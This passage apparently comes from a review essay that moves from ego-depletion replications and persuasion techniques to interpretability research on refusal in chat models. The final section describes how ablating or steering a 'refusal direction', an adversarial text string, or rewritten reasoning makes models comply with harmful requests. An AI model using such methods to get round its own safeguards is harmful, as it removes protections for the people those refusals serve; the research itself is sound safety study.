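where $\mathrm{SE}_i$ is the standard error of study $i$, which is larger in smaller studies. The intercept $\beta_0$ estimates what a study of unlimited size would find. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, an article on mental capacity, nobody reported a check for publication bias until Carter and McCullough obtained the data from the individual studies. When they corrected for it with this method, the effect disappeared and even came out slightly negative. Carter, Kofler and colleagues (2015), in *A series of meta-analytic tests of the depletion effect*, found "very little evidence" of a real phenomenon, at least with the usual laboratory methods.

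Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource*, thought this implausible because, if the true effect were zero, chance would make depletion improve performance as often as it impairs it, and journals would be eager to publish such surprises. But a researcher who finds that radish-eaters persist longer may well suspect a botched experiment and never write it up. The correction also has a weakness, since it extrapolates to a study far larger than any in the data. Other psychologists objected that such techniques alone could not establish whether the effect was zero. Settling the question required new studies that would be published whatever their results.

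### The large replications

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reported the first big attempt to replicate the effect. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a method and an analysis before they saw any data. In 23 laboratories, 2,141 people watched words on a screen and pressed a button when they saw the letter "e". The depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near another vowel. Everyone then saw sets of three digits and picked the odd one out, which is harder when its position conflicts with its value, as in 112. The difference between the groups was a $d$ of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Discover Magazine noted that two laboratories found a significant effect and a third found one in the opposite direction.

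Baumeister and Vohs replied that the organisers had chosen a poor task. They doubted that it engaged the processes the theory is about, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*. In the older paper version of the letter task, people first cross out every "e" until it becomes a habit, which they must then override when the rule changes. The computer version left out this first phase. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister says that he suggested several procedures that had worked, but that the organisers rejected them all because they wanted something quick and easy to run on a computer. He also points to a reanalysis of their data, which found the expected effect to the extent that the first task had depleted people, though that extent was limited. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison,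 because people who find a task exhausting may differ in other ways from those who don't.

Vohs then led a replication designed to meet the complaint, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Experts on depletion proposed tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Twenty laboratories used the habit-forming version of the letter task, followed by impossible tracing puzzles like those used in 1998. Another sixteen had people write about a recent trip, with or without a ban on words containing "a" or "n", and then answer questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has. Independent analysts ran the main tests on data with disguised labels to keep the organisers from influencing the result.

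The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. The difference between the depletion and comparison groups was a $d$ of 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. In the tracing task, the depletion group gave up after roughly 16 and a half minutes, about 27 seconds sooner than the comparison group. The radish group of 1998 had given up more than ten minutes sooner than its comparison group.

The analysts also compared two hypotheses, one with no effect and one with an effect of around 0.30. The data were about four times as likely under the first. This is evidence against an effect of around 0.30 but is much less informative about one of 0.08, the analysts' best estimate assuming there is an effect.

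People's effort ratings make it hard for defenders to argue that the tasks failed to deplete them. People found the writing task with banned letters far more effortful than the ordinary one ($d$ = 3.09), yet their later scores were almost identical to the control group's ($d$ = 0.01). The letter task produced a much smaller difference in effort ($d$ = 0.46) and, if anything, a larger effect on later scores ($d$ = 0.12).

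The results by laboratory also bear on the argument about missing surprises, because they show that reversals are common when every result gets published. In 13 of the 36 laboratories, the depletion group did slightly better than the control group. One of those 13 laboratories belonged to Mark Muraven, who co-wrote the 1998 paper.

Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of participants under their planned rules, mostly for errors, for using their phones or for not being native speakers. With everyone included, $d$ was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister counts this as a success that an editor made the team bury in a supplement, although the paper's abstract reports it. The estimate with exclusions was 0.06, which is much the same tiny effect, and the 0.08 reached significance because the sample was larger.

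Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021) found slightly more support for the theory in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*. They tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. Participants first did the Stroop task, in which they named the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the colour the word spelled. They then did the antisaccade task, in which they had to look away from a flash instead of towards it. The effect was significant but small, with a $d$ of 0.10, or 0.16 without participants who might have responded at random.

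A few minutes of self-control may have a small effect on what people do next, or none. If $d$ is 0.10, a control participant outperforms a depleted one about 53% of the time, and a researcher needs about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the older experiments were far smaller, and the large effects they reported are hard to explain without selective publication or a lot of luck.

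### Forty minutes instead of five

Self-control might still run down if people used enough of it. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that the earlier replications had been too gentle. They had people do a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a task in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, some in laboratories and some online, the effect size $d$ was between 0.31 and 0.35 and barely varied between samples.

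| Replication | First task | Second task | People tested | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | Spotting "e" on a screen | Odd digit out | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues | Crossing out "e", or writing without "a" and "n" | Impossible tracing, or estimation questions | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | Stroop | Antisaccade | 1,775 | 0.10 |
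| Dang and colleagues | Antisaccade for 30 to 40 minutes | Responding or holding back | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

Even the theory's critics accept this result, but they disagree with its defenders about what it shows. Baumeister thinks it should settle the case. In *Self-control and limited willpower* (Baumeister, André and colleagues, 2024), he and his coauthors had already called the effect's replicability "well established" and recommended longer, stronger manipulations to make sure that people are fatigued.

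In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht finds the new evidence convincing but says it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. The original theory made the more surprising claim that resisting cookies for a few minutes could use up a special resource. Inzlicht points out that the new result doesn't support the more than a thousand older studies, because most of them used brief tasks. Findings that link depletion to impulse buying or prejudice would need new tests with long tasks and, by his estimate, about 320 participants each.

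Inzlicht's argument is stronger. Both of the 2025 tasks involve holding back a quick response, so they are poor evidence that a single resource supports everything from dieting to solving geometry problems. Forty minutes of the same exercise also leaves people bored and perhaps annoyed. The two sides agree that prolonged effort matters outside the laboratory. Both cite doctors who prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on and medical staff who clean their hands less often late in a shift. The remaining question is whether tired people are unable or unwilling to exert self-control.

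### Unable or unwilling

Muraven and Slessareva (2003), in *Mechanisms of Self-Control Failure*, found that depleted people performed better when they believed their efforts would help others or benefit themselves. In other experiments, a small gift or a comedy video removed the depletion effect. These results are unexpected if depleted people have run out of something, because a reward should not then help them much.

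These findings led psychologists to treat the decline as a decision about effort. Put simply, a person keeps going with a disagreeable task as long as

$$B > c + w$$

where $B$ is what they expect to gain by continuing, $c$ is how unpleasant the effort feels, and $w$ is the value of saving energy for later. Earlier effort could change any of these quantities. A person may then give up with plenty of strength left, and a reward that raises $B$ can get them going again.

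In Inzlicht and Schmeichel's 2012 account, earlier effort changes $B$ and $c$. After exerting self-control, people feel less inclined to exert more, and their attention shifts from what they ought to do to what they would enjoy. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025) supports part of this account, finding that people respond more strongly to rewards after exerting self-control. However, Vohs and her co-authors found no drop in self-reported motivation. That is a problem for the account, though people may not notice or admit a small loss of interest.

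*A Critical Examination of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Darowski, 2011) found a similar decline after tasks that differed in effort but required no self-control. If that is right, a general reluctance to keep working explains the effect better than the depletion of a resource reserved for self-control.

People may also hold back because they expect to need their strength later, which raises $w$. *Conserving Self-Control Strength* (Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley, 2006) tested this with 93 students. Some spent five minutes trying not to think about a white bear, while others did multiplication problems, and the two groups rated their tasks as equally tiring. The experimenter then told everyone they would hold a hand in ice water and afterwards watch a very funny comedian. Half expected to have to keep a straight face throughout the comedy. The students who had suppressed thoughts of the bear and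 also expected to suppress their laughter took their hands out of the water soonest. They also rated saving their strength as more important than the other students did.

This design is clever because an event that hasn't happened yet can't have used anything up. But each group had only about 23 students, and the crucial result was barely significant. Darowski tried a similar three-task procedure and found no evidence of conservation, although motivation still affected performance.

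Beliefs could matter too, since people have to judge how tired they are. Clarkson, Hirt, Jia and Alexander (2010) separated actual from perceived depletion. They gave participants a demanding or an easy first task, then feedback that offered some of them an outside cause for how they felt. People who can blame their surroundings for feeling drained may conclude that they are less depleted than they thought. Participants who thought themselves less depleted did better on later tests of persistence and attention, whichever first task they had done. Perceived depletion also made a difference in the fourth experiment, which used a persuasive message as the test. Job, Dweck and Walton reported in the same year that the depletion effect disappeared in people they had convinced that willpower is unlimited.

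The large replications give this account mixed support. Vohs and her co-authors found that believing that willpower is limited made no difference to the size of the effect. They found a larger effect among people who said the first task had tired them, but those people may simply have been more tired.

Most of the evidence for these rival theories also comes from small experiments with brief tasks, the same kind that produced the inflated estimates of depletion. If a few minutes of self-control has almost no effect, a theory of motivation or belief has little to explain. *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025) varied both depletion and the reward for doing well in 172 people, and used systolic blood pressure to measure effort. People tried harder when the reward was larger, but the demanding first task changed neither their effort nor their performance.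 This result fitted neither the account that depletion makes people less motivated nor the account that they try harder to make up for what they have lost.

Defenders of the resource theory have accepted much of the argument. Baumeister and Vohs wrote in 2016 that the idea of a brain running out of fuel was "no longer tenable". The best candidate for the fuel had been glucose in the blood, but their own laboratories failed to reproduce the drop in glucose after a brief effort, and sometimes found a rise. In their revised theory, the body conserves energy long before it runs short. They borrow the idea of a "central governor" from research on muscle fatigue. The governor has no direct measure of the remaining fuel, so it relies on an estimate based on signs of recent exertion. People can override it when they have a good reason to continue.

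Under this revision, a person who gives up after a hard task still has resources left and has made something like a decision, perhaps an unconscious one. Baumeister and Vohs maintain that the decision is reasonable because the resource is scarce. Their best evidence is an experiment in which people given a position of power showed no depletion on the next task but did much worse on a surprise task after that, as if the earlier effort had used up a limited supply. The experiment tests the idea well, but it too used brief tasks. Repeating it after forty minutes of demanding work, with a large reward for the second task and an unannounced third one, would show whether tired people who do well on the second task then do worse on the third.

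## Why people give in to repeated requests

People also use self-control to refuse requests. Someone who turns down a fundraiser has to think of a reason, put up with an awkward moment and perhaps repeat both when the fundraiser asks for something else. If this effort draws on a limited resource, a person who keeps saying no should become easier to persuade, even about something unrelated. Earlier requests also change how the last one looks. A donation of £10 seems modest after a request for £100, and it is harder to refuse a charity after signing its petition. Psychologists have used both ideas to explain why people agree to things at the end of a conversation that they would have refused at the start.

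### Arguing back as a form of self-control

People can resist an argument by recalling their existing opinion, dismissing the speaker or the message, or arguing back (Albarracín and Karan, 2022, *Resistance to Persuasion*). Arguing back probably takes the most effort, because it means following the argument and finding its faults.

Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, tested whether using self-control makes it harder to resist persuasion afterwards. Participants did a task that either did or did not demand self-control, then read a message in favour of a policy they opposed. Those who had used self-control resisted the message less, mainly when its arguments were bad, presumably because they missed faults that the others noticed.

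Burkley (2008) ran four studies of persuasion and self-control, according to a summary quoted in the blog post *Is offering candy to dieters a great way to sell them a car?* In one, people who had resisted a persuasive message did worse on a later test of self-control. In the other three, people who had already used up some self-control were easier to persuade. In the last of these, this was especially true when the arguments were strong.

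So Burkley found the larger effect with strong arguments, and Wheeler and colleagues found it with weak ones. A simple model shows how the same theory can fit both. Suppose that resisting an argument takes an amount of effort $e$, and that people resist if they have at least that much strength left. If a rested person has strength $R$ and a tired person has $r$, tiredness changes the outcome only when

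$$r < e \le R$$

If even tired people can easily resist weak arguments, tiredness will make a difference only with strong ones, and if strong arguments persuade everyone, it will make a difference only with weak ones. Nobody measured $e$, $r$ or $R$ separately, so the theory could have explained either result after the fact.

The large replications of ego depletion found tiny effects. That is a reason to doubt that a few minutes of self-control makes people much easier to persuade, although the replications didn't test persuasion.

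### The first request as a drain

In *Acts of Benevolence*, Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009) extended the theory to sequences of requests. They proposed that dealing with an opening request uses up self-control, and that people then fall back on rules of thumb, such as returning favours, helping people they like and behaving consistently. If the rule that comes to mind favours saying yes, they comply. The researchers tested this in six experiments.

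| Experiment | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 students | Twenty questions about eating habits, or none | 74% against 40% agreed to keep a food diary for two weeks |
| 2 | 60 people in a town centre | Hard questions about car emissions, or none | 4.3 against 7.1 correct answers on a reasoning test |
| 3 | 37 students | Hard or easy questions about tax | Volunteered for 2.3 against 0.95 future studies |
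| 4 | 108 students | Hard or easy letter task | 96 against 42 minutes of help offered after a favour; 43 in both groups without one |
| 5 | 100 students | Hard or easy tracing task | 88.5% against 65.4% volunteered after a compliment; 70.8% against 87.5% without one |
| 6 | 84 students | A promised gift that fell through, or a plain request | €0.63 against €0.14 donated on average |

Experiment 4 separates tiredness from the rule of thumb most clearly. Half the students did the habit-breaking version of the letter task, and the rest simply crossed out every "e". The experimenter then did some students a small favour by excusing them from a dull maths test. Finally, the students read a request on a computer to say how much time they would give to help with research. Among those who had received the favour, tired students offered more than twice as much time as rested ones, a difference of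 1.16 standard deviations. Tiredness made no difference among students who had not received the favour, and the favour made no difference among rested students.

Even on this evidence, tired people don't simply agree to whatever comes next. In experiment 5, tired people who got no compliment volunteered somewhat less often than rested people, though the difference was not statistically significant. Experiment 6 used a questionnaire to measure self-control as a personality trait, and the broken promise raised donations only among people who scored low.

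These experiments also tested the effort of answering questions or doing tasks more than the effort of refusing. In a follow-up to experiment 2, 46 people either answered eight questions about their health and habits or pointed out landmarks on a map. Both conversations lasted about two and a half minutes, but the people who had talked about themselves gave up on an impossible puzzle after 62 seconds, while the others lasted 142 seconds. Fennis and colleagues suggest that refusing is also tiring, because it is awkward and people worry about the impression they make, but they left that idea for later research.

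The true effects may be smaller than these experiments found. Four of the six experiments gave results that were only just significant, with p-values between 0.038 and 0.048. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if there is no real effect.) When studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about 4% of their significant results have p-values between 0.038 and 0.05, so four in one paper suggest luck or selective reporting. Experiment 4 gave a much clearer result, but a similar letter task changed persistence by only about 0.12 standard deviations in the replication by Vohs and colleagues. Tiredness might affect offers of help more than it affects persistence, but a tenfold difference is hard to believe.

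### Tired people who resist more

If tired people follow rules of thumb, a rule that favours saying no should make them harder to persuade. *Mindless resistance to persuasion* (Janssen and Fennis, 2017) tested this in four experiments. In two of them, people with low self-control complied with a request less often than people with high self-control when the situation breached the norm of returning favours. In another, they viewed a product less favourably when its advertisement carried a disclaimer. In the last, they reacted more negatively to a message when they had evidence that other people disapproved.

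This is a problem for the idea that refusing draws on a reserve. If it does, people with little self-control should be worse at refusing no matter which cue is present. The results fit better with the idea that people who are tired or have little self-control think less about a request and follow the most obvious cue. A pushy salesman might then do worse with a tired customer than with a rested one. Some of the same researchers produced the evidence for both this explanation and the original, so this one also needs independent replication.

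A warning can also help tired people resist. *Forewarned is forearmed* (Janssen, Fennis and Pruyn, 2010) found that depleted people complied less with a request if they knew someone was about to try to influence them. The researchers think the warning led people to save their remaining strength for the request. This fits Muraven and colleagues' finding that people who held back on one task did better on the later task they were saving their strength for.

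A warning can't restore people's strength, so these people must have had enough to refuse all along. The warning may also have worked more simply, by cueing them to say no and helping them see a friendly opening question as part of a sales pitch. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving people another demanding task between the warning and the request. People should do worse on that task if they are saving their strength, but as well as anyone else if the warning only changes how they see the request.

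Pressure can also make people more resistant. Albarracín and Karan describe reactance, in which people who feel a message threatens their freedom try to recover it by doing the opposite. Controlling and forceful language makes this more likely. A person who hears the same demand for the fifth time may be more tired than at the start but also more determined to refuse.

### When a small request comes first

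The foot-in-the-door technique is to make a small request and follow it with a larger one. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, describes the 1966 experiments by Freedman and Fraser that gave the technique its name. The researchers telephoned housewives and asked them to let several men into their homes to list and classify all their household products. About 22% of the women who had received no earlier call agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap in a call several days before. Among women who had only agreed to answer the questions, 33% let the men in, as did 28% of those who had only heard about the organisation. Neither figure was significantly higher than 22%.

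In a second experiment, the researchers asked homeowners to put up a large billboard about safe driving in their front gardens. Fewer than 17% of those with no earlier request agreed. Two weeks earlier, other homeowners had received a small request, either to display a little sign or to sign a petition. The sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Of those asked to display the sign about safe driving, 76% agreed to the billboard, compared with about 48% in the other three groups. A different person made the second request and gave no hint of a connection with the first.

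Displaying a small sign can't leave anyone tired two weeks later. Fennis and colleagues point out that answering the questions about soap had a larger effect than agreeing to answer them, which they take as evidence that effort matters. But they accept that people should recover during a delay, and suggest that those who comply after a delay have more considered reasons. So depletion is a possible explanation only when the two requests come close together.

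Freedman and Fraser's explanation was that people who agree to a small request start to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. Bem later developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out their own attitudes as they would someone else's, by looking at what they do. If they helped without an obvious outside reason, they conclude that they are helpful.

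Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir tested this in 1979 by asking people to take part in a five-minute telephone discussion about pedestrian safety and offering half of them $1.50, an outside reason to agree. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had done the first call unpaid, 64% agreed, compared with 45% of people who had received no earlier call and 33% of those offered payment. The paid and unpaid calls took the same effort, so depletion doesn't explain the difference. According to self-perception theory, payment matters because people can attribute their first yes to the money rather than to their own character.

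Another comparison holds the number of questions constant. Gueguen, Joule and colleagues (2013) stopped men in the street and asked them to fill in a long questionnaire about food at home, and 30% agreed. Other men first answered eight quick questions about odd jobs. Of these men, 60% then agreed to the questionnaire if the quick questions invited the answer "no", and 83% agreed if they invited "yes". Answering eight questions was about equally tiring in both cases. Perhaps saying yes repeatedly made another yes come more readily, but this effect was immediate and can't explain the billboard results.

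The self-perception explanation also has problems. Gorassini and Olson (1995) found that people who had agreed to a small request saw themselves as more altruistic, on average, and were more likely to agree to a larger one. But the people whose view of themselves changed weren't the ones who became more compliant. Dolinski also objects that people deal with many other requests over two weeks and refuse some of them. It is hard to see why agreeing to display one sign should affect their view of themselves more than everything else they do.

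Dolinski proposes instead that people agree to small requests without much thought and only ask themselves why they agreed when a larger one arrives. They then use the earlier yes to decide what to do. This is closer to reinterpretation than the original theory is. If helping once permanently changes someone's character, it also changes their policy. But someone who looks back at an earlier decision to judge a new request may have the same policy as before, with more evidence about what fits their past behaviour. Experiments that measure only whether people comply can't easily distinguish these possibilities.

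### When a large refusal comes first

In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester first asks for something so demanding that people refuse, then asks for less. This looks like more promising evidence for depletion, because people refuse before they agree.

In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues asked students on a university campus to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and only four (16.7%) agreed. They asked a second group to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. The students refused, but twelve (50%) then agreed to the zoo trip. When the researchers described both options to a third group and let them choose, six (25%) agreed to the trip. Each group had only 24 students.

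The result has held up better than many from that period. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Germany and found similar rates of compliance, as they report in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* They approached 410 people, compared with 72 in the original, according to Genschow's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*. Theirs is the only replication listed in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

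The technique usually has a much smaller effect than in the zoo experiments. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reviews the research on people and cites a pooled odds ratio of 1.46. That would raise compliance from the 16.7% who agreed to the direct request in 1975 to about 23%.

If refusing wears people down, a first refusal should make them more likely to agree to a second request, even one that asks for just as much. Cialdini and colleagues tested this by asking 24 students to take the young people to a museum for two hours, and then asking about the zoo. Sixteen refused the museum trip, and only one of them agreed to the zoo. Those sixteen were probably less willing to help to begin with, so the fairest comparison uses all 24 students. A third of the 24 agreed to the zoo trip, the same proportion as among students who were asked only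 about the zoo. Genschow and colleagues made a similar comparison and also found that a large opening request worked better than a small one. In these studies, refusing once made people more likely to comply only when the second request asked for less.

Cialdini and colleagues explained this as an exchange of concessions. The requester has given some ground, so the other person feels obliged to do the same. Another possible explanation is contrast, since two hours seems short after a request for two years. In both explanations, the person reinterprets the request. The same trip seems less demanding by contrast, or it seems like an offer to compromise, which makes refusing seem less reasonable.

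There is less evidence for contrast. The students who chose between the two options could compare them just as easily, but they agreed half as often as those who had refused the larger one first. Abrahams and Bell (1994) asked people to spend either 10 or 30 hours helping to organise a march for people with AIDS, then asked them to sponsor it. The opening request raised compliance from 26% to 66% overall, but its size made no difference. A third explanation is that people feel guilty about refusing a good cause and agree to the second request to make up for it.

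### A new requester or a week's delay

The door-in-the-face effect depends on who makes the second request. Dolinski reports that it disappears if the second request comes from someone else. According to Jordan's review, changing the requester can reverse the effect, unless the first requester stays present.

The concession account predicts this result, because a stranger who makes a smaller request hasn't given up anything. Guilt fits less well because, as Dolinski points out, people could relieve it by helping someone else with a similar request. A drained reserve would not predict the result, since a person whose reserve is low after refusing should be more likely to agree to anyone's next request.

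The delay between requests also matters. In a 1975 experiment by Cann, Sherman and Elkes, callers asked people to hand out 15 leaflets about road safety to their friends, and 62% agreed when there was no earlier request. Other people first refused a request to stand on a pavement for two hours and count cars. When the leaflet request followed at once, nearly 90% agreed. When it came in another call seven to ten days later, 50% agreed, which was not significantly different from 62%. Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012) reviewed later experiments and found no advantage to making the larger request first once more than a day had passed.

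Depletion explains the effect of a delay better, since a rested person should refuse as firmly as before. *Are you in for the long run?* (Boom, 2009), a student thesis, found that depletion affected persuasion less after people had a chance to recover. But guilt also fades with time, so the delay doesn't favour depletion over guilt. The concession account has more trouble explaining the delay's effect because, as Dolinski notes, people often return favours years later. Perhaps a concession counts only while the two requests seem to belong to the same negotiation. After a week, a call about leaflets may seem like a new request rather than a smaller version of the old one.

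Recovery with rest can't explain why a new requester removes the effect, because the person being asked gets no rest when the requester changes. People may well find it easier to refuse a stranger than someone they have already disappointed, but their relationship with the requester would then explain the difference without assuming that refusing depletes a reserve.

Two other findings could fit either guilt or depletion. The technique works better for charities than for businesses. This fits guilt, since few people feel bad about refusing to buy something, but it could also fit depletion if turning down a good cause takes more effort. Terrier and Joule found in 2008 that the technique also works less well if the requester says from the start that a refusal would be understandable. Saying this makes people feel less guilty about refusing, but it probably makes refusing less tiring as well.

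Sometimes an earlier refusal makes people firmer. Paska (2002) asked drivers at a supermarket to sign a petition to abolish parking spaces for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. She first asked other drivers to help collect signatures. All of them refused, and only 12.5% then signed the petition. In a second experiment, a third of students signed a petition against public support for the homeless, but nobody signed after refusing to join a protest about it. The depletion and concession accounts both predict the opposite result, the concession account because Paska had moved to a smaller request each time. Perhaps the larger request made people think about what the petition was for, or perhaps refusing once made them see themselves as people who don't support such causes.

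## How refusal and harmfulness appear in a model's activations

When a person gives in, psychologists have to infer from behaviour whether the person's strength to resist has fallen or the request has come to look different. With a chat model whose weights are public, researchers can record the activations at every layer and token, change them and observe the effect on the reply. Since 2024, this work has produced separate measures of how strongly a model tends towards refusing and how harmful it represents a request to be. These two measures should change differently under depletion than under reinterpretation.

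### From averages to a direction

Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. To find a refusal direction in that space, researchers run the model on two sets of requests and subtract one average activation from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} x_i, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

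Here $R$ is the set of refused requests, $A$ is the set of accepted ones, and $x_i$ is the activation for request $i$ at a fixed layer and token. Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat r$, a direction of length 1. The projection of any activation $x$ onto that direction is the single number

$$p = x \cdot \hat r = \sum_j x_j \hat r_j$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (2.1, 0.5) for refused requests and (0.1, 0.5) for accepted ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 0). A new request with the activation (0.3, 2.0) has a projection of 0.3, much closer to the accepted average of 0.1 than to the refused average of 2.1. In a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, Maskey and colleagues found almost no overlap at layer 11 between the projections of harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered.

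Most of this work stems from a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who subtracted the average activations for 128 harmless instructions from those for 128 harmful ones. Chat models refuse nearly all such harmful instructions, so the two sets differ in harmfulness as well as in refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead.

### Changing the activation and leaving the request alone

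Harmful requests use different words from harmless ones, so a direction calculated from the difference between their average activations could separate the two groups without affecting the reply. To test for an effect, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the component along the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so general damage to the models did not explain the loss of refusal.

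These experiments show that the direction plays a causal role, because they change nothing else about the model or the request. Adding the direction is enough to produce a refusal, and removing it shows that refusals normally depend on it. Later studies used random directions to test whether any push of the same size would change the reply. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports on 13 selected cases where a model had stopped refusing. Restoring the lost movement along the refusal direction brought back the refusal in 11 of them, while an equally large push in a random direction did so in one. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a refusal direction found in one kind of model still works when researchers map it into another kind, including models without attention, and that a random direction doesn't.

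Text alone can also move a model's activations along this direction. Arditi and colleagues found that a string of text that made a small model, Qwen 1.8B, comply with harmful instructions also lowered the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions. A random string of the same length left the alignment high, so dilution can't explain the difference between the two. With the first string, the parts of the attention mechanism that contribute most to refusal shifted from the harmful instruction to the string itself. These results come from a single such string on a single model.

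### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that are incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of non-compliance in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0.

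Despite these differences, adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction from questions that treat the model as human produced refusals that stressed its non-human nature, while directions from harmful requests produced moral judgements or safety warnings. The main results come from adding the directions very strongly, which leaves little room for refusal rates to differ. Gemma refused at least 92% of requests whichever direction the researchers added. Joad and colleagues describe a similar pattern at lower strengths, although some directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

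Across a mixed set of requests, removing a single category's direction ended at most 14% of Gemma's refusals and 39% of Llama's. Removing a direction computed from all eleven categories ended 81% of Gemma's and 70% of Llama's. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from four collections, so their direction was probably closer to this pooled one than to any single category's.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled more tightly for topic by using 213 sets of four prompts, each set sharing a topic and format. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model couldn't know, another asked for something unsafe, and the other two were answerable versions of these. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. The researchers also trained probes, which are small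 classifiers that read a property from activations. A probe trained on safety refusals was right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and that later layers specify the reason.

Cosines alone are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that just before the reply, activations in four models vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions can look alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine exceeds 0.51 by chance about one time in twenty. The effect of removing the pooled direction is better evidence that different refusals have something in common.

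Depletion requires something like this common component, because refusals on one topic could hardly weaken refusals on another if each kind had its own mechanism. The shared component makes depletion possible, but these experiments used separate requests and didn't test whether one refusal affects the next.

### When the model reasons before it replies

When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, that reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the refusal depends on this reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests that it normally refused, pushed its activations away from refusal, and varied what happened to the reasoning.

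| Activations | Reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Written anew during the push | 94% |
| Unchanged | Taken from the run with the push | 48% |

The same push worked far more often without the original reasoning, so that reasoning helped sustain the refusal. The rewritten reasoning produced compliance in almost half the cases, even without any change to the activations. In this model, then, the refusal direction and the written reasoning each account for part of the decision. The experiment covers one fairly small model, and Yang and colleagues did not test which statements in the reasoning mattered.

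Reblitz-Richardson found a similar effect in GPT-OSS-20B, in a very small sample. When the model's reasoning began by treating a harmless request as suspect, the model refused all seven times. When the reasoning began by excusing a harmful request, the model complied with six of ten requests it had been refusing. On a system that drops earlier reasoning, the model must therefore decide again at each turn of a long conversation, without the reasoning that supported its last refusal.

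### Harmfulness apart from refusal

In its reply about yoga, Gemma gave danger as its reason, which suggests that the refusal direction might represent danger. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat template adds markers after the request.

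At the end of the request, the model's activations group by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they group by whether the model will accept or refuse. When the model went on to accept a harmful request, its activations were first close to those for other harmful requests, then closer to those for accepted requests. When it went on to refuse a harmless request, they were first close to those for other harmless requests, then closer to those for refused requests.

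The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, at the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues report in their slides that its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to tell the two apart. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction representing harmfulness should push the answer toward "Certainly".

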